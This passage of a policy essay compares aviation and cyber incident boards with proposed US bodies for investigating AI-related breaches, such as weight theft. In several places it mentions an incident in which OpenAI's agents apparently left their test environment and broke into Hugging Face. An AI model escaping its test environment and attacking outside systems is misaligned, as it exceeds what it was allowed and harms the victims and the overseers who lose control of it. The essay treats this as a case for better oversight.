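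Federal law also keeps the board's report, including its conclusion about the cause, out of lawsuits for damages, though plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual findings. A family suing an airline can show the jury the board's measurements of a cracked bolt, but needs its own expert to testify that the crack caused the crash. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods proposed a similar arrangement for breaches, in which companies would disclose the facts but keep the analysis confidential. In aviation, the public can read the analysis as well.

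### Letting manufacturers take part

The NTSB has only about 400 employees, who can't know every aircraft in detail. It therefore invites companies and organisations with relevant expertise to join an investigation as "parties". After an airline crash, these typically include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The law makes the FAA a party too. The parties lend engineers, who work in groups led by NTSB investigators. They may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives, and they may not release findings without the board's permission. They can propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members decide on the cause.

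Critics object that many parties to an NTSB investigation expect to be sued. In a 1999 study that the NTSB commissioned, RAND researchers concluded that the party system creates an inherent conflict of interest, and they advised the board to use more experts from universities and government laboratories. A manufacturer learns early which facts will matter in court, while the victims' families, who can't be parties, have no expert in the investigation.

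The party system lets a manufacturer argue for its own theory from inside an investigation, but the board can still reject that theory. In 1994 a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. Boeing argued that a pilot might have pressed the wrong rudder pedal. After more than four years, the NTSB concluded that a jammed valve had most likely turned the rudder in the opposite direction to the one the pilots wanted. In June 2024 Boeing gave journalists unpublished details about a door panel that had blown off one of its aircraft in flight. The NTSB then cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation.

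If a board like this had investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog would have been the natural parties. OpenAI's engineers could have explained their test environment, but the board would have decided which dates and decisions to examine. METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's choices on both. An AI board would also depend on its parties more than the NTSB does, and would need its own specialists to notice when a lab's engineers left something out.

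### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2020 security researchers discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software and used it to get into US government agencies. President Joe Biden responded in 2021 by ordering the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to review cyberattacks. DFRLab (2024), the digital research lab of the Atlantic Council think tank, describes the board as "born from" the SolarWinds failure. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the board in February 2022 with 15 experts from government and industry and room for up to 20, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board*.

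The board first reviewed a flaw in Log4j, free software built into many other programs. It then reviewed Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large technology companies. It had completed only these two reviews by January 2024, when the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held the hearing recorded in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Its third report, on Microsoft, had much more impact.

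### How Microsoft lost a signing key

When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a small file that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and log in without a password. In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft links to China began using a stolen Microsoft key to forge tokens and read email in Exchange Online, the company's email service for organisations. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems meant it also worked for business and government accounts.

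The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft hadn't noticed the intrusion when the State Department detected it in June. The department was able to detect it because it paid Microsoft extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert.

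| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2023 | The State Department reports the intrusion to Microsoft |
| 11 July 2023 | Microsoft discloses it publicly |
| 11 August 2023 | DHS announces the board's review |
| 6 September 2023 | Microsoft publishes its explanation of how the key got out |
| November 2023 | Microsoft tells the board that the explanation was inaccurate |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects the published explanation |
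| 2 April 2024 | DHS publishes the board's report |

Microsoft said in September that the hackers had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a copy of working memory that a signing system saved when it crashed in April 2021. According to Microsoft, a software error had left the key in the dump, staff had moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging, and the hackers had later got into an engineer's account that could reach it. Microsoft admitted that it no longer had logs proving the theft.

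In fact, Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the board this in November but left the September post unchanged. The board kept asking when the company would correct the post, and Microsoft did so in March, six months after publishing it and three weeks before the board's report came out. Microsoft still suspected that the key had leaked through the debugging network, but now described the crash dump as only a hypothesis. The board wrote that Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

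The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. The board also questioned other large cloud providers and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked. A forensic firm working for Microsoft would have had trouble getting that information from Microsoft's competitors. In May 2024 Microsoft tied part of its senior managers' pay to security, and in June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

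The board probably had no better forensic evidence than Microsoft did, but it could ask the same awkward question for months and was going to publish the answer. A similar board might do the same with a lab that prematurely announced that nobody had copied its weights. But such a board could not replace missing evidence. Microsoft hadn't kept the logs that might have solved the case, and the board's report leaves the central question open.

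### Why the board was easy to stop

The board had no subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated, but it had a strong reason to, because it sells a great deal of software to the US government. A private lab with no such contracts might have refused.

Members of the Cyber Safety Review Board served part-time and kept their other jobs. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) contrasts them with the NTSB's full-time members and recommends a mix of both, with a robust public process for handling conflicts of interest. Part-time members know how attackers currently work, but some of them worked for competitors of the companies under review. Google's Heather Adkins, the board's deputy chair, stepped aside for the Microsoft report, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, took her place. This worked because many companies employ people who understand cloud security.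 On an AI board, all the members from other labs would have a stake in a case about one lab. If they all stepped aside, there might be few members left who could understand the evidence.

The board never investigated SolarWinds, although Biden's order required it to start there. DHS officials argued that others had already studied the attack closely. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the hackers had exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product that a company employee had warned about years before. A proper review might well have revealed this sooner, perhaps before the Exchange Online intrusion. DHS ran the board, one of its senior officials chaired it, and the department was itself a victim of the SolarWinds attack.

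At the end of 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Donald Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, saying in a memo that it wanted to avoid misusing resources. The board never published a report on Salt Typhoon. Four Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, asked DHS to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

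A memo could stop the inquiry because the board existed only by executive order. DHS had seen this weakness and sent Congress a draft bill, CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023). It would have written the board into law and given it a limited subpoena power, but Congress didn't pass it. The bill would still have left the board inside DHS, and a law can't force an administration to appoint members or pay for staff.

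### Two bills for a new board

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Markey objected to the public "learning critical details piecemeal" from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures. The day before, OpenAI had confirmed the Medicare intrusion in Australia, which it had reported to the government through a general email inbox.

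On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA, which is part of DHS.

| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | An independent body that coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA |
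| Members | Five, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five years, no more than three from one party | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Which cases | Major incidents in federal civilian systems and non-federal ones, particularly critical infrastructure | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to cyberterrorism or AI |
| Opening a case | No special vote reported | Majority vote, with published selection criteria |
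| Evidence | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information; no subpoena power reported |
| Near misses | Included, with a voluntary, anonymised reporting system | None reported |
| Result | Public findings and recommendations | Causes and recommendations; regular oversight by Congress |
| Legal effect | Doesn't assign fault or liability | Doesn't assign liability or enforce rules |

Markey closely copied the NTSB's membership rules. According to ExecutiveGov, his board would also investigate the government's failures of regulation and coordination. It would therefore need to be independent of the agencies. A board inside CISA would find such failures harder to investigate, for example if CISA had received an early report of a theft and done nothing. DFRLab argued in 2024 that the old board benefited from being in DHS and should stay there for the time being, since a new body can use an existing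 department's staff, secure rooms and contacts. That argument is much weaker now that DHS has shut the board down.

The majority vote stops a chair from pursuing a private quarrel, but it could also let a cautious majority avoid a case that would embarrass the government or a popular company. The published criteria in the ROOT CAUSE Act would at least let outsiders ask why the board had not investigated a case that met them.

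Subpoena power matters more than anything described above. The Cyber Safety Review Board managed without it when investigating a single cooperative company. In a case like the July 2026 attack, a board that could obtain only the victim's logs would have made no more progress than Hugging Face did before 20 July.

Accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act differ slightly on liability. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the board's reviews wouldn't assign liability, while ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says that nobody would face liability based on its findings. The difference matters to a lab's lawyers because, under the first rule, a plaintiff might still show the board's report to a jury. The aviation law prevents this, and an AI board would probably need the same explicit rule before engineers would speak to it freely.

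### Would either board investigate stolen weights?

Neither bill seems to name model weights. Johnson describes Markey's board as a response to cyberattacks by AI agents, and says it would review those that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Under that description, the board wouldn't investigate a foreign spy who copied a model from a private lab. ExecutiveGov describes a broader scope that includes major incidents in non-federal systems generally, though critical infrastructure is the main concern.

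There is some precedent for the broader reading. Biden's order gave the Cyber Safety Review Board much the same remit, covering significant incidents in federal civilian or non-federal systems, and the board used it to review Lapsus$'s attacks on private companies. The US government also counts information technology as critical infrastructure, although it's arguable whether a lab's training cluster belongs to that sector. A theft of weights by outsiders would therefore probably qualify, but a lab's lawyers could contest this, and the lab's logs could expire during the dispute.

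The ROOT CAUSE Act seems a better fit in scope. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers major cyber incidents that affect national security, and a foreign state having a copy of a frontier model is fairly clearly a national security problem. But a majority of the board, say four of seven members, would still have to vote to investigate, and the lab could withhold its records if the board had no subpoena power.

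It is less certain that either bill would cover theft by an insider. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's documents from an account that Google had given him, so he did not have to break into its systems. Some US legal definitions of a cyber incident include any unauthorised harm to the confidentiality of information, which would cover an employee like him, but others focus on intrusions. Congress could settle all these doubts with one sentence listing unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, by anyone, as an incident the board may investigate.

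Such a sentence already exists in another bill.

### The FRONTIER Act: reports and verification

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The sponsors took it from a 269-page draft they had released seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, so it wasn't a response to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI acknowledged two days before the bill was introduced.

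The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state laws but drops the condition that somebody must die or be injured for a theft to count. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, any unauthorised change to them, any exfiltration of them and any loss of control of a model. As in New York, they would have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if someone's life or health was in imminent danger.

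The reports would go to a new Commerce Department under secretary for AI security, who could require more detail by regulation. A developer that reported late could pay up to $1 million for each day of delay, so a lab that hid a theft for a month would risk about $30 million. That is much more than the penalties in New York, but still small compared with the value of a frontier model.

The bill doesn't define loss of control. OpenAI's agents had clearly left their test environment by 20 July, when the company linked them to Hugging Face, so a report would have been due on 23 July. A strict regulator might have set the deadline much earlier, because a team at OpenAI had noticed models reaching the internet in late May.

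The under secretary would have to review each report, but the bill's reporting rules don't provide for anyone to visit the lab and collect evidence. The bill relies on two kinds of private organisation for outside scrutiny. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it follows its own safety rules. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation. This government-licensed body would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, including those for models the developer uses only internally.

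The developer would have to give a verification organisation unredacted records and let it examine systems and question staff. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the organisation would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time.

Verification still answers a different question from an investigation:

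| | Verification organisation | Investigation board |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | After something has gone wrong |
| What it asks | Are the safeguards good enough? | What happened, and why? |
| Whose records it sees | One developer's | Those of everyone involved, if it has subpoenas |
| Who brings it in | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | The government |

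Suppose a verifier reports that a lab's access controls are adequate, and three months later a contractor steals a copy of a model. The verifier knows the systems and could explain them to investigators within hours. But it would also have to ask why it had missed the weakness, and under the bill it could lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable protection. It would keep the licence if it could show that it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate repair, and that the lab hadn't carried out the repair. It would therefore have a strong interest in finding such a warning in its earlier reports.

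Aviation keeps the two jobs apart for this reason. The FAA approves an aircraft before it flies, and the NTSB can say after a crash that the FAA should not have approved it. Likewise, an investigation of a breach should treat a verifier's reports as evidence and the verifier as a witness. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would learn of a theft within days, and a board with subpoena power could then find out how it happened.

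### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026, and the last publicly reported step for each seems to be its introduction. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A House hearing on 2 December gave some idea of the prospects for public investigation boards. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies in January. Morgan Plummer of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require reports of serious incidents and access for independent evaluators. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another non-profit, wanted agencies to use existing laws. He argued that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials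 and supervised the runs, so courts could hold them to a standard of reasonable care.

Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked how well a rule could work if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed completely by then. This is a fair objection to detailed technical standards but a weaker one to a board, because legislators can authorize a board to collect logs and question witnesses without predicting what the next model will look like. Chilson's point can also support a board, because before a court can decide whether people at a lab took reasonable care, someone has to establish what they decided and what they knew at the time.

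### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Unlike an accident report on metal fatigue, a public account of how a thief got past a lab's defences could help the next thief. Intruders also change their methods once exposed, as the Chinese unit that Mandiant identified did. A board should therefore not publish a weakness that other labs still have. There are few frontier labs, so it could warn all of them privately first.

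Silence is usually worse than publication, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose three other labs have the same weakness, each has a 4% chance per year of having its weights stolen through it, and each could repair it within two months of hearing about it. If the board says nothing, the labs can expect 0.12 thefts in a year (3 × 4%). If it publishes at once and this doubles the risk until the repairs are done, they can expect 0.04 (3 × 4% × 2 × 2/12). If it warns the labs privately and publishes after two months, they can expect 0.02. Publication loses its advantage over silence if the repair takes years, as it might when the weakness is in the hardware. In that case the board should publish the organisational causes and withhold the technical one.

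Much of the evidence would also be secret. A board might need to see a model's architecture, the lab's remaining weaknesses or an intelligence agency's reports. US law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could similarly publish a description of the evidence and keep the originals in a secure room. Classified material is harder, because readers would have to take the board's word for what it proved. The board could list separately the conclusions that rest on evidence readers can't check.

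Another problem is the small number of cases. The NTSB investigates well over a thousand aviation accidents a year, most of them in small private aircraft, and can see patterns in them. Only one or two leaks of leading models' weights are publicly confirmed. A board that investigated only such leaks would have idle staff, lose its best people and be out of practice when a serious theft happened. Both bills avoid this by covering cyber incidents generally. Near misses would supply more cases, and aviation has a good system for collecting them. Since 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has taken confidential reports from pilots and others about errors that did no harm. Pilots who report promptly can avoid some penalties for unintentional violations. Markey's near-miss system would work similarly. Anthropic found its fourth incident only after disclosing the first three, which suggests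 that labs would have plenty to report if they looked.

When the US attorney general decides that somebody may have caused a crash deliberately, the NTSB must give the FBI priority. Nearly every theft of weights is deliberate, so a board that copied this rule would yield to the FBI in most of the cases people want it to investigate. It would keep the cases that resemble accidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to break in. A better rule for breaches would let both work at once. The FBI would decide whom to question first and could ask the board to wait a fixed period before publishing anything that might warn a suspect. The board would get its own copies of the logs at the start, because it can examine a lab's failures without knowing who exploited them.

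Even then, a board that has to vote before taking a case would be too slow to preserve the evidence itself. Much of the evidence on a training cluster would be gone within a week, unlike wreckage from a crash. DHS announced the Microsoft review eight weeks after the State Department reported the intrusion. A lab that keeps logs for 30 days would by then have deleted all its logs from before the report. The law that creates the board should therefore require labs to preserve their records as soon as they suspect a serious breach, whether or not the board later takes the case.
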